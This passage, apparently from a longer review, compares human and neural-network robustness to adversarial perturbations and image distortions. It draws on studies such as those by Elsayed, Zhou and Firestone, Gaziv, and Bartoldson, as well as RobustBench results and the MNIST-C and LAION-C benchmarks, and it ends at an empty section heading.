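Experimenters build the perturbation on one or more networks and show the perturbed images to people, hoping that the attack transfers. This can only expose weaknesses that people share with those networks. If an attack fails, people may be robust, or the attack may have targeted the wrong features. Measured human robustness is therefore an upper limit on true robustness, just as a network's measured robust accuracy is when the attacks are weak.

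Comparing a network under white-box attack with people under transfer attack favours the people. A fairer comparison is between people and a second network that the attacker also has not seen, and the best experiments on human vision include such a network.

### Brief glimpses

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed their attack to transfer. They optimised each perturbation against ten networks at once, and put a layer in front of each network that blurred the image away from its centre, as the eye does. Each pixel could change by up to 32 steps on the 256-level scale, or about 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 1. A change of this size is noticeable, but the object is still clear to a person who has time to look.

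The 38 participants saw each photograph for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns, and then chose between two answers, such as cat and dog. The exposure was kept short to limit feedback in the visual system and to make people err often enough for small effects to show. As a control, participants also saw photographs with the same perturbation added upside down.

People made more mistakes when the perturbation was the right way up than with the upside-down control. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) appears to report the same experiment as Elsayed and colleagues, since the participant numbers match in every condition. It gives the increase as 4 to 9 percentage points. The attacks succeeded 57% to 89% of the time on two networks that Elsayed and colleagues had not used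 to build the images, while upside-down perturbations changed fewer than 1.5% of the networks' answers.

Perturbations might raise the error rate only by degrading the image. To rule this out, Elsayed and colleagues also showed photographs for which both answers were wrong, such as an aeroplane altered to resemble a dog when the choice was between cat and dog. People chose the target category more than half the time in all three groups of images, so the perturbations carried some information about it.

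Elsayed and colleagues stated that people without a time limit were generally not fooled, but mostly left readers to confirm this from the printed examples. Veerabadran and colleagues later ran the cat and dog test on 50 people with no time limit. They got 13.5% of the attacked images wrong, compared with 8.9% of the controls. Some difference therefore remained, but part of it may arise because the perturbation covers details that distinguish a cat from a dog.

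### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can tell what a network mistook an image for. They ran eight experiments with 1,800 people, and in most of them participants had to guess a machine's answer. In the first experiment, each participant saw abstract patterns that a network had confidently labelled as objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel, and chose between the network's label and a random one. Participants chose the network's label 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

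Zhou and Firestone ran an experiment with 100 MNIST digits that an attack had altered by changing up to 14% of the pixels. Participants had to say which digit the network had classified each image as, and the original digit was not an option. Zhou and Firestone reported that 89% of participants chose the network's answer more often than expected by chance.

That percentage counts people, and says little about how often each of them agreed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that participants matched the network on 16% of the digits, where guessing would give 11%. They showed how the original measure could mislead with an experiment that offered 48 labels for each of 48 images. A participant counted as agreeing after two matches, and half of those with exactly one match counted too. Blindfolded people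 would get two or more matches 26.4% of the time and exactly one 37.2% of the time, so the measure would report agreement for

26.4% + 37.2% ÷ 2 = 45% of them.

The real participants scored about 90% on this measure, but they matched the network on only 10% of the images. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched it on even half of the images.

People's agreement with the network also depended on the answer options. The network had labelled one image, a glowing orange curve, as a volcano, which is an easy guess when the other labels are random. Dujmović and colleagues instead offered "volcano" with "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can all contain such a curve. Over ten images, agreement fell from 49.8% with random labels to 28.5% with competing ones, where guessing would give 25%. On one set of noise-like images that a network trained on MNIST had classified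 as digits, people's answers matched the network's no more often than chance.

Zhou and Firestone offered a different reason why some attacks do not transfer to people. A network receives exact pixel values, while people see through an eye and a screen, and some famous perturbations are too small to change any pixel on a monitor. Dujmović and colleagues replied that other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people see clearly but disregard.

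Guessing another system's mistake is also different from making it. Zhou and Firestone pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, and that a classifier, which must output a label, can't express the difference. Their experiments show that people find some resemblance in these images, but not that people misread a 4 as a 7.

### A biased choice is not a mistake

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether people are affected by perturbations of the size usually used to attack networks, from 2 to 16 steps on the 256-level scale, and gave them unlimited time. In one experiment, each of 389 participants saw two copies of the same photograph, such as an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks participants chose the copy that looked more like a cat, and in others the one that looked more like a truck. Their choices for the same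 pair changed with the question, so they could not have been responding only to which copy was sharper or more distorted.

Across the four perturbation sizes in this experiment, participants chose the answer that the networks predicted, on average, 5 to 7 percentage points more often than the 50% expected from guessing. The effect was reliable even for a change of two steps.

At that size, people followed the perturbation on 52% of trials. A network that had played no part in building the images followed it on 85.3%. A simple model helps to compare these figures. Suppose that the perturbation decides the answer on a share q of trials and that the rest are coin tosses. The observed rate is then

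q + (1 − q) / 2,

which gives q = 4% for people and q = 71% for the network.

Even the 4% were not mistakes, because neither copy of the omelette is a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues found relatively few errors when participants classified a single altered image at 16 steps, a change eight times as large. A small bias in a forced choice is therefore very weak evidence that a person with unlimited viewing time would confidently misidentify the object in a photograph.

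### Perturbations from robust networks

The perturbations in these studies came mostly from ordinary networks. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, used adversarially trained networks instead and found a far larger effect on people. They altered photographs within an L2 budget of 30 and showed each one for 200 milliseconds, with no noise pattern afterwards. The 119 participants chose among nine categories, including dog, bird, fish and crab.

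About 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category about 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary network had hardly any effect, and neither did blending in part of a photograph of the target category. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

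An L2 distance of 30 is not large for these images. Each has 150,528 pixel values, so a change spread evenly across them moves each value by 30 ÷ √150,528, or about 0.08. Two unrelated photographs are typically about 130 apart, and people can still recognise the object after random noise of length 30 is added. As with MNIST classifiers, resistance to random noise is little evidence of resistance to a change whose direction is deliberately chosen.

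Gaziv and colleagues also attacked a second robust network, trained separately from the one that designed the perturbations. Disrupting people's perception took about twice as large a change as disrupting this network to the same degree, a much smaller gap than between people and ordinary networks. The researchers call their figures lower bounds on human sensitivity, because their networks only approximate human vision and may miss changes that would affect people more.

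Recent evidence suggests that robust networks still approximate human vision poorly. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images on which two of four robust networks confidently disagreed, such as by calling the same picture a lion and a race car. Sixty people then chose between the two labels with no time limit. Each network predicted a person's choice 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority choice of other people predicted it 85.0% to 86.8% of the time.

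The four networks' average agreement with participants had to be close to 50%, because the two networks in each pair always gave opposite answers and each human choice could match only one. The result shows that none of the four stood out as more human-like. Seventeen other robust networks, which were not used to make the images, provide a better measure of the gap. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Attacks designed on such networks could easily miss weaknesses that only people have.

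Brain recordings are another way to judge how well a network substitutes for a person. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that tiny perturbations from robust networks, unlike those from standard ones, follow directions that matter to areas of the visual cortex responding to faces, bodies and scenes. The study used existing scans, and its researchers note that it is unknown how such perturbations affect actual brain responses.

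### Digits on which people disagree

Synthetic images can also make people disagree about digits. For *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*, researchers used a diffusion model to draw digits that one classifier would read as, for example, a 3 and another as a 7, or that a single classifier would rate as equally likely to be either. They then asked people which digit each image showed, and kept 116,715 answers from 246 participants. People's answers were clearly divided for more than half of the images. Ambiguous digits were still harder to produce than ambiguous photographs of objects.

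The researchers next tuned classifiers to individual participants and generated images meant to make two particular people give different answers. When the two did split between the intended digits, each person gave the answer predicted for them about 12 percentage points more often than with images made without tuning. With tuning, the share of images that split a pair rose by only about 3 points.

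These are new drawings, with no original digit and no limit on the change, so nobody in the experiment made an error. But they show that people give different answers near the boundary between two digits, so a model that disagrees with one person there may agree with another.

### What a fair test must fix

The main experiments differ in almost every condition that affects the result:

| Experiment | People | Viewing time | Choice | Size of change | Result |
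|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elsayed and colleagues | 38 | 63 or 71 ms, then noise | 2 categories | 32 of 255 steps | Errors 4 to 9 points above control |
| Zhou and Firestone, digits | 164 | No limit | 9 digits, original left out | Up to 14% of pixels | 16% matched the network (chance 11%) |
| Veerabadran and colleagues, smallest change | 389 | No limit | 2 copies of a photograph | 2 of 255 steps | 52% followed the attack (chance 50%) |
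| Gaziv and colleagues | 119 | 200 ms | 9 categories | L2 distance of 30 | About 90% left the original category |

Viewing time is the first thing to consider, because people make errors even on unaltered photographs when they see them very briefly. A test can set a moderate limit, as *LAION-C* (2025) does by allowing 2.5 seconds for distorted images, but a claim about ordinary human vision also needs a test with no time limit.

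People and models should choose from the same list of answers. With only two options, a slight leaning toward the wrong one counts as a full error, and a participant who sees a third object can't say so. Borji added "cannot tell" to his list. He also never showed anyone the same photograph at two levels of change, because a clear version would give away the answer to a degraded one.

Image size affects what people and models can detect. The photographs covered about 14 degrees of the visual field in the study by Elsayed and colleagues, and about 6 degrees in the one by Gaziv and colleagues. Image size also affects how much change per value a given L2 distance represents. An average change of 0.08 per value gives an L2 distance of 30 on a large colour photograph, but 0.08 × 28, or about 2.2, on an MNIST digit.

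The attacker should have equal access to people and networks, which in practice means testing both with transferred perturbations. For digits, a person can also design an attack and check it by eye. When Tramèr and colleagues tried this, hand-made changes of 0.4 per pixel altered people's answers far more often than automated ones did. Nobody seems to have asked skilled people to design attacks within the small L2 budgets where networks fail.

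The source of the true label is the hardest condition to specify. Elsayed and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the label of the unaltered photograph, assuming that the change was too small to alter what the image showed. They could defend this because people with more time still saw the original object. If people with unlimited time see something else, there is no better human judgement, and the image may have changed category. The label would then have to come from something other than human judgement, such as a record of what the camera photographed.

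Noticing a perturbation is different from being fooled by it, because a person can notice the change and still name the object correctly. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a study in which 330 people judged whether images had been altered by 1 to 8 steps out of 255.

### Do people have adversarial examples too?

Those who think human vision has adversarial examples can cite theory as well as experiment. Veerabadran and colleagues cite an argument by Ford and colleagues that any classifier in a space with very many dimensions must have adversarial examples if it makes some errors under random noise or natural variation. People do make such errors, so the argument applies to them too. It does not imply that people and networks share the same adversarial examples, so failed transfer attacks do not refute it. In experiments,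 Gaziv and colleagues found that changes of modest size to ordinary photographs can redirect most human answers.

Dujmović and colleagues interpret the earlier evidence the opposite way. They note that human accuracy in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues fell by less than 10%, while networks misclassified the same images with high confidence. They conclude that people and current networks recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. Their paper predates the work with robust networks, so it does not address the strongest opposing result.

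Much of the remaining dispute is about which label is correct after an image has been altered. People are easy to fool if a photograph of a dog must still count as a dog after any change within an L2 distance of 30. But the altered photographs contain recognisable features of the new category, so a viewer who reports a crab may be describing the picture correctly. By the definition of human-level robustness used for MNIST, a classifier should then change its answer too. None of these studies has shown that people with unlimited time confidently misname an object that is still, by some independent standard, what it was before. Ordinary networks routinely make this mistake, even when the perturbations were designed on other networks.

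## How large is the gap on photographs under attack?

Researchers have tested more defences on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten categories, than on any other set of photographs. The best network on its main leaderboard classifies about 75% of the test images correctly under attack. In a small 2024 study, people averaged about 90% under the same kind of attack. The attack alters some photographs so much that they no longer show what the label describes, so nobody can expect a score of 100%.

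### A common test

CIFAR-10 consists of photographs measuring 32 by 32 pixels, with 10,000 set aside for testing. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in 100 categories. ImageNet has more than a million larger pictures in 1,000 categories and is closer to ordinary photography.

The usual L-infinity budget is 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for ImageNet. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change every red, green and blue value by up to eight steps on the 256-level scale. That is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, roughly a tenth of the usual budget on MNIST.

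Croce and Hein published AutoAttack in 2020 as a fixed suite of attacks, so that results from different groups would be comparable. Robey lists its four parts as APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB and Square Attack. Both APGD attacks use projected gradient descent and choose their own step sizes. APGD-CE raises the loss on the correct label, while APGD-T pushes the image towards particular wrong labels. FAB searches for the smallest change that alters the network's answer. Square Attack recolours random square patches and keeps the changes that help, using only the network's output scores and no gradient. A photograph counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

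RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks defended networks by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed suite of attacks. An attack tailored to one defence can be stronger than a fixed suite, but it takes a long time to design and can't be standardised. The leaderboard's makers therefore accept only types of network for which they argue a fixed suite is accurate enough.

The rankings from late 2020 show why researchers needed a common test. An undefended network classified 94.78% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, but 0.00% under attack. Under attack, four published defences scored below 1.5%, the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scored 44%, and the top-ranked network scored 66%.

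AutoAttack could still miss the most harmful changes. Robey compared its results on the leaderboard's top networks with those of BETA, an attack derived from a different formulation of adversarial training. BETA gave almost identical accuracies in only 30 steps. Since the two attacks work differently, this agreement is some evidence that the leading scores are not badly inflated.

### The best scores

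Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected the results of all 186 adversarially trained networks on the leaderboard. These were the leaders in July 2026, with accuracies in per cent:

| Dataset and budget | Under AutoAttack | Ordinary photographs |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 75.28 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 87.28 | 95.51 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 44.78 | 75.13 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 62.12 | 78.80 |

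The CIFAR-10 task at 8/255 is the one that researchers report most often, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021).

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a method from 2024 that modifies a network after adversarial training. It suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. These variations contribute little to accuracy, but attacks exploit them. The leaderboard has no network newer than 2024. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have stopped submitting their networks.

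### How robustness grows with computing power

The CIFAR-10 record before MeanSparse was 73.71%, set by Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They were investigating why such a small dataset was still unsolved. One possible reason was that nobody had trained a large enough network on enough data.

They carried out 238 training runs, most of them with networks of 6 million to 316 million weights and between 5 million and 100 million artificial photographs. From the results they derived a scaling law, a formula that predicts a network's loss from the size of the network and its training set:

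L = A / N^α + B / D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. For perfectly realistic artificial photographs, the fitted values were A = 6.69, B = 9.89, E = 0.48, α = 0.24 and β = 0.23. The two fractions shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E remains however much computing power the trainer has.

A second fitted formula converts the loss into accuracy under attack:

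accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L.

The two formulas together give the following predictions. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so over the first three rows it increases a hundredfold from one row to the next.

| Weights | Training images | Predicted accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 316 million | 100 million | 74% |
| 3.16 billion | 1 billion | 81% |
| 31.6 billion | 10 billion | 85% |
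| No limit | No limit | 90% |

These accuracies are for a 40-step gradient attack, under which networks score about one percentage point higher than under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that matching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips.

The scaling law also showed that earlier researchers had wasted computing by training networks that were too large on too few images. With a better balance, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, about one point more than a network of 267 million weights trained with the same amount of computing. The record network had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million images, including repeats. It classified 93.68% of ordinary photographs correctly.

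### How firm is the ceiling?

As the network and dataset grow without limit, both fractions approach zero and the loss approaches 0.48. The predicted ceiling is therefore 1.2575 − 0.7496 × 0.48 = 0.898, or about 90%.

This figure assumes perfect artificial photographs. For one of the best image generators that Bartoldson and colleagues used, the remaining loss was 0.56, which corresponds to a ceiling of 84%. A more complex formula that also covered their lowest-quality images gives a remaining loss of 0.52 for perfect images, or a ceiling of 87%. Their best real network was 16 points below the highest of these ceilings, so all of them are long extrapolations. It is more certain that larger networks and datasets bring steadily smaller gains.

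### When people also fail

The ceiling could be below 100% because of a weakness in adversarial training, or because nobody can classify some of the attacked photographs correctly. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that their record network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team assigned each attacked image to one of the ten categories and rated their confidence as low or high, then did the same for the original photographs.

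The participants' average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the originals, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Assuming that people would correctly classify all 7,371 images that the network got right, the researchers estimated average human accuracy over the whole test set at 90.46%. This implies that people got about 1,675 of the 2,629 difficult images right, or 64%.

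Bartoldson and colleagues note that this closely matches their predicted ceiling of 90%. Some of the match may be luck, because other versions of the calculation put the ceiling at 84% or 87%. The sample was also very small, with only three people who already knew the dataset, and the attack targeted the network rather than people.

### What invalid images do to the gap

The researchers called an attacked image invalid if it no longer recognisably showed the object in its label. They counted an image as valid if one person had chosen the correct label with high confidence, or if at least two of four labellers (three people and OpenAI's multimodal model GPT-4) had chosen it. By this rule, 1,902 of the 2,629 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

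In 39% of the invalid images, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network. The attack had added convincing features of another category, such as a bird or a deer. The other invalid images showed no clear object. The mismatch between pixel norms and meaning that affects MNIST therefore also affects photographs, even though the attack budget is much smaller.

Removing the invalid images from the test set gives a second comparison:

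| | All 10,000 images | 9,273 valid images |
|---|---|---|
| Record network of 2024 | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People, estimated | 90.46% | 96.46% |
| Difference in points | 16.75 | 16.97 |

The network falls 26 points short of a perfect score and 17 points short of people, so using people as the benchmark shrinks the gap by about a third. Leaving out the invalid images raises both scores by about six points, so the gap between them hardly changes. On the valid images, the network's error rate is 20.5%, almost six times the human rate of 3.5%.

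The comparison favours people because it assumes that they make no mistakes on the 7,371 images they did not see, and because their own answers helped decide which images were valid. The attack also did not cause all of the network's errors, since the network misclassified 632 of the 10,000 test photographs without it.

MeanSparse has since raised the record by 1.57 points, to 75.28%. The new leader has the same design and nearly the same ordinary accuracy as the 2024 network, so it is probably that network with MeanSparse added. If the human estimate also holds for attacks on the new leader, the gap between people and machines is now about 15 points.

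Invalid images may also harm training. Bartoldson and colleagues found that the weaker attack used in adversarial training can turn a photograph of a horse into one that people might take for a dog. The network then learns to call that image a horse. They suggested removing such images from training as well as from tests, but their evidence that training produces them was preliminary.

### A multimodal model on the same images

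GPT-4 classified 1,160 of the 2,629 attacked images correctly, or 44%, compared with 64% for people. The attack had targeted neither GPT-4 nor people, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But GPT-4 was not tested on the original photographs, so the effect of the attack can't be separated from any difficulty GPT-4 had with such tiny pictures.

In a preliminary test on some of the images, GPT-4's performance also improved by about 5% when Bartoldson and colleagues told it that the images might have been attacked.

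The record network got all 2,629 images wrong because the researchers had selected only images that fooled it. GPT-4's higher score therefore shows only that attacks that fool the record network do not always fool GPT-4. As Bartoldson and colleagues noted, it does not show that GPT-4 is more robust. They used a preview version of GPT-4 that newer models have long since surpassed, so the result does not indicate how robust multimodal models are in 2026.

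The computing required is one obstacle to using the same defence on models of this size. An ordinary training step needs about as much computing as three passes through the network. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack on every image needs about 27 passes, nine times as much.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Adversarial training also makes networks worse at classifying ordinary photographs. Papers on robustness seldom show by how much, because they usually compare a new network with earlier robust ones. Bunzel calculated the drop in accuracy for every network on the leaderboard. The table shows the average drop, in percentage points, against the best undefended network and against an undefended network of exactly the same design.

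| Dataset and budget | Compared with the best network | Compared with the same design |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The comparison with the best network exaggerates how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, because some of the best networks have more modern designs or were trained on huge outside image collections. Bunzel tried to exclude networks trained on extra data, but the best score stayed the same for every dataset, so the labels he used to identify those networks may be inaccurate.

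Comparing networks of the same design comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training, but Bunzel found exact matches for only 90 of the 186 networks, nine of them for the L2 budget. He also took the undefended scores from different publications, so those networks may have been trained in different ways.

Robust networks lose less ordinary accuracy on ImageNet than they used to. Their average accuracy rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024, while the best undefended score rose from 88% to 91%. But the loss is still substantial on CIFAR-10, where the most robust network misclassifies 6.4% of ordinary photographs, about thirteen times the best undefended network's 0.5%.

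### A contest with no limit on the attack

AutoAttack scores depend on a size limit. Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest without one. The task was to tell birds from bicycles, and the winner would be a classifier that never made a confident mistake. The proposed rules were:

1. A defender publishes a classifier, including its code and weights. It may answer "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain.
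2. To qualify, the classifier must answer correctly on 80% of a set of ordinary photographs. It may abstain on the rest.
3. Attackers may submit any image they like, with no limit on how it differs from a real photograph.
4. Human judges label each submitted image. If they all agree that it clearly shows a bird and the classifier answers "bicycle", or the reverse, the defence is broken.
5. The first defence to survive 90 days of official competition wins half of the prize money. The other half goes to successful attackers.

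These rules avoid the problem of invalid images, because people label the attacked image itself. The classifier is penalized for invariance failures but not for ambiguous pictures. The standard is lower than human-level robustness in one respect, since a classifier may abstain on every image from an attacker, including those that people find obvious.

The organisers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks, to check that classifiers could withstand at least those. They used 1,000 L-infinity changes, 1,000 rotations and shifts, and 100 images from the Boundary Attack. The contest's code repository, *unrestricted adversarial examples*, gives these scores, in per cent, for classifiers that answer on 80% of the images:

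| Classifier | Ordinary photographs | Rotations and shifts | L-infinity | Boundary Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, trained on ImageNet | 100 | 92.2 | 1.6 | 4.0 |
| TRADESv2, January 2019 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | 95.0 |
| LLR_ADV_TRAIN, December 2019 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The warm-up also had a version with two classes of MNIST digits. The organisers' baseline, which used the adversarial training method of Mądry and colleagues, scored 100% on ordinary digits, 19.6% against L-infinity changes and 0% against the other two attacks. The repository's summary of leading entries lists no better result for the digits.

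LLR_ADV_TRAIN, by Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato, appeared to solve the bird and bicycle warm-up. In April 2020, the organisers said they were checking this claim and preparing the full contest, according to a copy of their status note on Ecosyste.ms. The full contest apparently never opened. The organisers last updated the code on 17 September 2020, the date still listed on Good First Issue's *unrestricted adversarial examples* page in December 2025.

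A perfect warm-up score is weak evidence of robustness, because defenders knew the attacks in advance. Brown and colleagues had predicted that the warm-up would attract "uninteresting defenses" that worked only against those attacks. The full contest would have let attackers study LLR_ADV_TRAIN and choose any image of a bird or a bicycle that might fool it.

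## Do people still cope better with distorted and unusual images?

Noise, blur, fog and stray marks can make an image hard to recognise even without an attacker. In 2018 people coped with such distortions much better than neural networks. By 2025 the best models matched or beat the best human observers in a laboratory test with six unfamiliar distortions. But people and models still tend to fail on different images, and their mistakes follow different patterns.

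### Distorted digits

*MNIST-C* (Mu and Gilmer, 2019) applies 15 distortions to the MNIST test digits. Some, such as noise, blur and fog, imitate a poor camera or bad weather. Others rotate or shift the digit, draw a zigzag across it, reduce it to its outline, or swap black and white within a vertical stripe. Mu and Gilmer started with 31 distortions, set each to a strength that hurt networks' performance but left the digits readable, and kept 15 that caused different kinds of failure.

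The table gives the percentage of digits that three classifiers classified correctly under some of these distortions. The adversarially trained network was trained with the method of Mądry and colleagues.

| Distortion | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network | ABS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.2 | 98.4 | 99.0 |
| Black and white specks | 95.2 | 57.5 | 97.1 |
| Brightening | 97.3 | 44.6 | 98.1 |
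| Fog | 91.7 | 65.2 | 52.1 |
| Inverted stripe | 91.5 | 62.5 | 24.4 |
| Shifted position | 56.3 | 53.8 | 50.2 |
| Outline only | 67.2 | 79.8 | 62.8 |
| Average of all 15 distortions | 90.7 | 78.8 | 81.4 |

The published averages are slightly higher, at 91.2%, 80.1% and 82.5%, because they count the unaltered digits as a sixteenth condition.

The ordinary network made about twelve times as many errors on distorted digits as on clean ones, but still had the best average of the six models tested. The adversarially trained network made more than twice as many errors as the ordinary one. Mu and Gilmer connect this to the thresholds that adversarially trained networks apply to single pixels. Brightening probably lifts the black background past those thresholds, which would explain the score of 44.6% on brightened digits. ABS compares whole images, so an inverted stripe probably makes every drawing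 a poor match.

A network trained on the same distortion it was tested on scored about 99% on average. When Mu and Gilmer instead trained the network on 30 of the 31 distortions and tested it on the remaining one, average accuracy rose only from 90.4% to 91.7%. Accuracy on shifted digits rose from 56% to 87%, but accuracy on the inverted stripe fell from 91% to 75%.

Mu and Gilmer looked at the distorted digits themselves and reported that a person could easily read most of those the ordinary network got wrong. This is convincing for a digit that has only moved to one side. But they did not test people, so there is no human error rate, and the size of the gap between people and the network on MNIST-C is unknown.

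### How the human lead on photographs shrank

In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) measured in detail how well people recognise distorted photographs. They collected 82,880 answers in twelve laboratory experiments, each with a different distortion. Observers saw a photograph for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then chose one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. As in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues, the short exposure was meant to limit feedback within the visual system, which the networks lacked.

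People and three leading networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People were slightly better at low contrast and much better with noise, blur and rotation. As the distortion grew, the networks also began to favour a few answers, and one labelled almost all very noisy images as bottles.

Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on distorted images. Each network far outperformed people on the distortion it was trained on, but often failed on others. The clearest case involved two kinds of noise that look similar to people. Uniform noise shifts every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white. A network trained on every distortion except one of these two scored only 11% to 14% on the one left out, where guessing would give 6.25%. A network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

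Three years later, *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 human observers on 17 sets of distorted images. The best models were more accurate than people on most of the sets. The size of the training set mattered most. Standard networks had learned from about a million photographs, and the models with larger training sets from between 14 million and 940 million. One model trained on 300 million images beat people by a large margin on average.

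People still led on five of the 17 sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred images, and images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. Adversarial training made networks worse at handling random distortions, as it had on MNIST-C, and stronger training did more harm.

The 2021 result had two weaknesses. Geirhos and colleagues again showed people each image for only 200 milliseconds, and acknowledged that people might do better with more time. They also could not be sure that the distortions were new to models trained on huge collections of web images.

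### Why older tests stopped measuring novelty

The standard test on distorted images was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 distortions to ImageNet photographs at five strengths. Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018), on the premise that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people. These distortions were new to a model trained only on clean ImageNet photographs, so its score measured how well it handled unfamiliar distortions.

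Web collections contain many blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures, so a model trained on them has already seen many of the distortions in ImageNet-C. In the 2018 experiments, training on distorted images was enough to produce superhuman scores. A high score on ImageNet-C therefore no longer shows whether the model can handle a distortion it has never seen.

*LAION-C* searched LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million images, for the distortions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar pictures. It then introduced six artificial distortions that should be very rare on the web. The new test set was about 70 units from the web collection, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C, on a standard measure that compares the features a network extracts from two sets of images. Stronger distortion could also increase this distance, so the result supports the claim that the new distortions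 are rare on the web but doesn't prove it.

### Six unfamiliar distortions

The distortions in *LAION-C* work as follows:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with a small picture of similar colour.
- Vertical lines redraws the photograph as short coloured line segments.
- Glitched shifts parts of the photograph sideways and pulls its colour channels apart.
- Luminance checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.
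- Geometric shapes covers the photograph with circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers covers it with small patches cut from other photographs.

Each of the six distortions has five strengths. The researchers tuned the strongest so that either people or a medium-sized model could only guess. They used 273 photographs from each of 16 classes, which gives 273 × 16 × 6 × 5 = 131,040 distorted images.

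They tested 58 models and 19 people. Each person practised on other distortions, then classified 600 images. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, more than twelve times as long as in the earlier experiments, and the person then had two seconds to choose a class. People earned a bonus for high accuracy.

The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The "best model" column gives the highest score for each distortion among the models with published results. EVA-G, a large model trained on tens of millions of images, had the highest overall score. ResNet-50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet.

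| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | Best model | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 42.8 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 53.6 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 70.8 | 78.2 | 65.1 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 97.2 | 98.6 | 80.1 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 54.2 | 21.2 |
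| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 36.5 | 7.0 |
| Average | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 70.5 | 54.1 | 19.9 |

On this test, people are no longer more accurate than the best models. The best person and the best model score within five points of each other on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images, and the best model leads by 18 to 41 points on the other three distortions. Models have improved since 2018, as an average person still scores more than twice as high as ResNet-50.

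The models' overall lead depends on which distortions the researchers chose. With only the first three, people and models would be about level. At the strongest setting, stickers and geometric shapes hide more than 90% of the object, and the researchers suspect that some models classify such images from the visible background. A model that does this can be correct without recognizing the object. People also beat every model at the strongest setting of vertical lines.

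Each participant seems to have seen only two of the six distortions, so the human score for each distortion comes from about six people. The "best person" average of 55.2% therefore combines the top scores of different people.

Neither people nor models used all the information in the images. One model initially scored 25% on stickers and 45% on mosaic. After training on more than 336,000 distorted photographs, it scored 67% on stickers and between 81% and 98% on the other distortions. Its initial score on geometric shapes is unclear, because one table gives 64% and another gives five scores that average 12%.

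GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which averaged 50.2%, both scored between the average person and the best. Both are now old models.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

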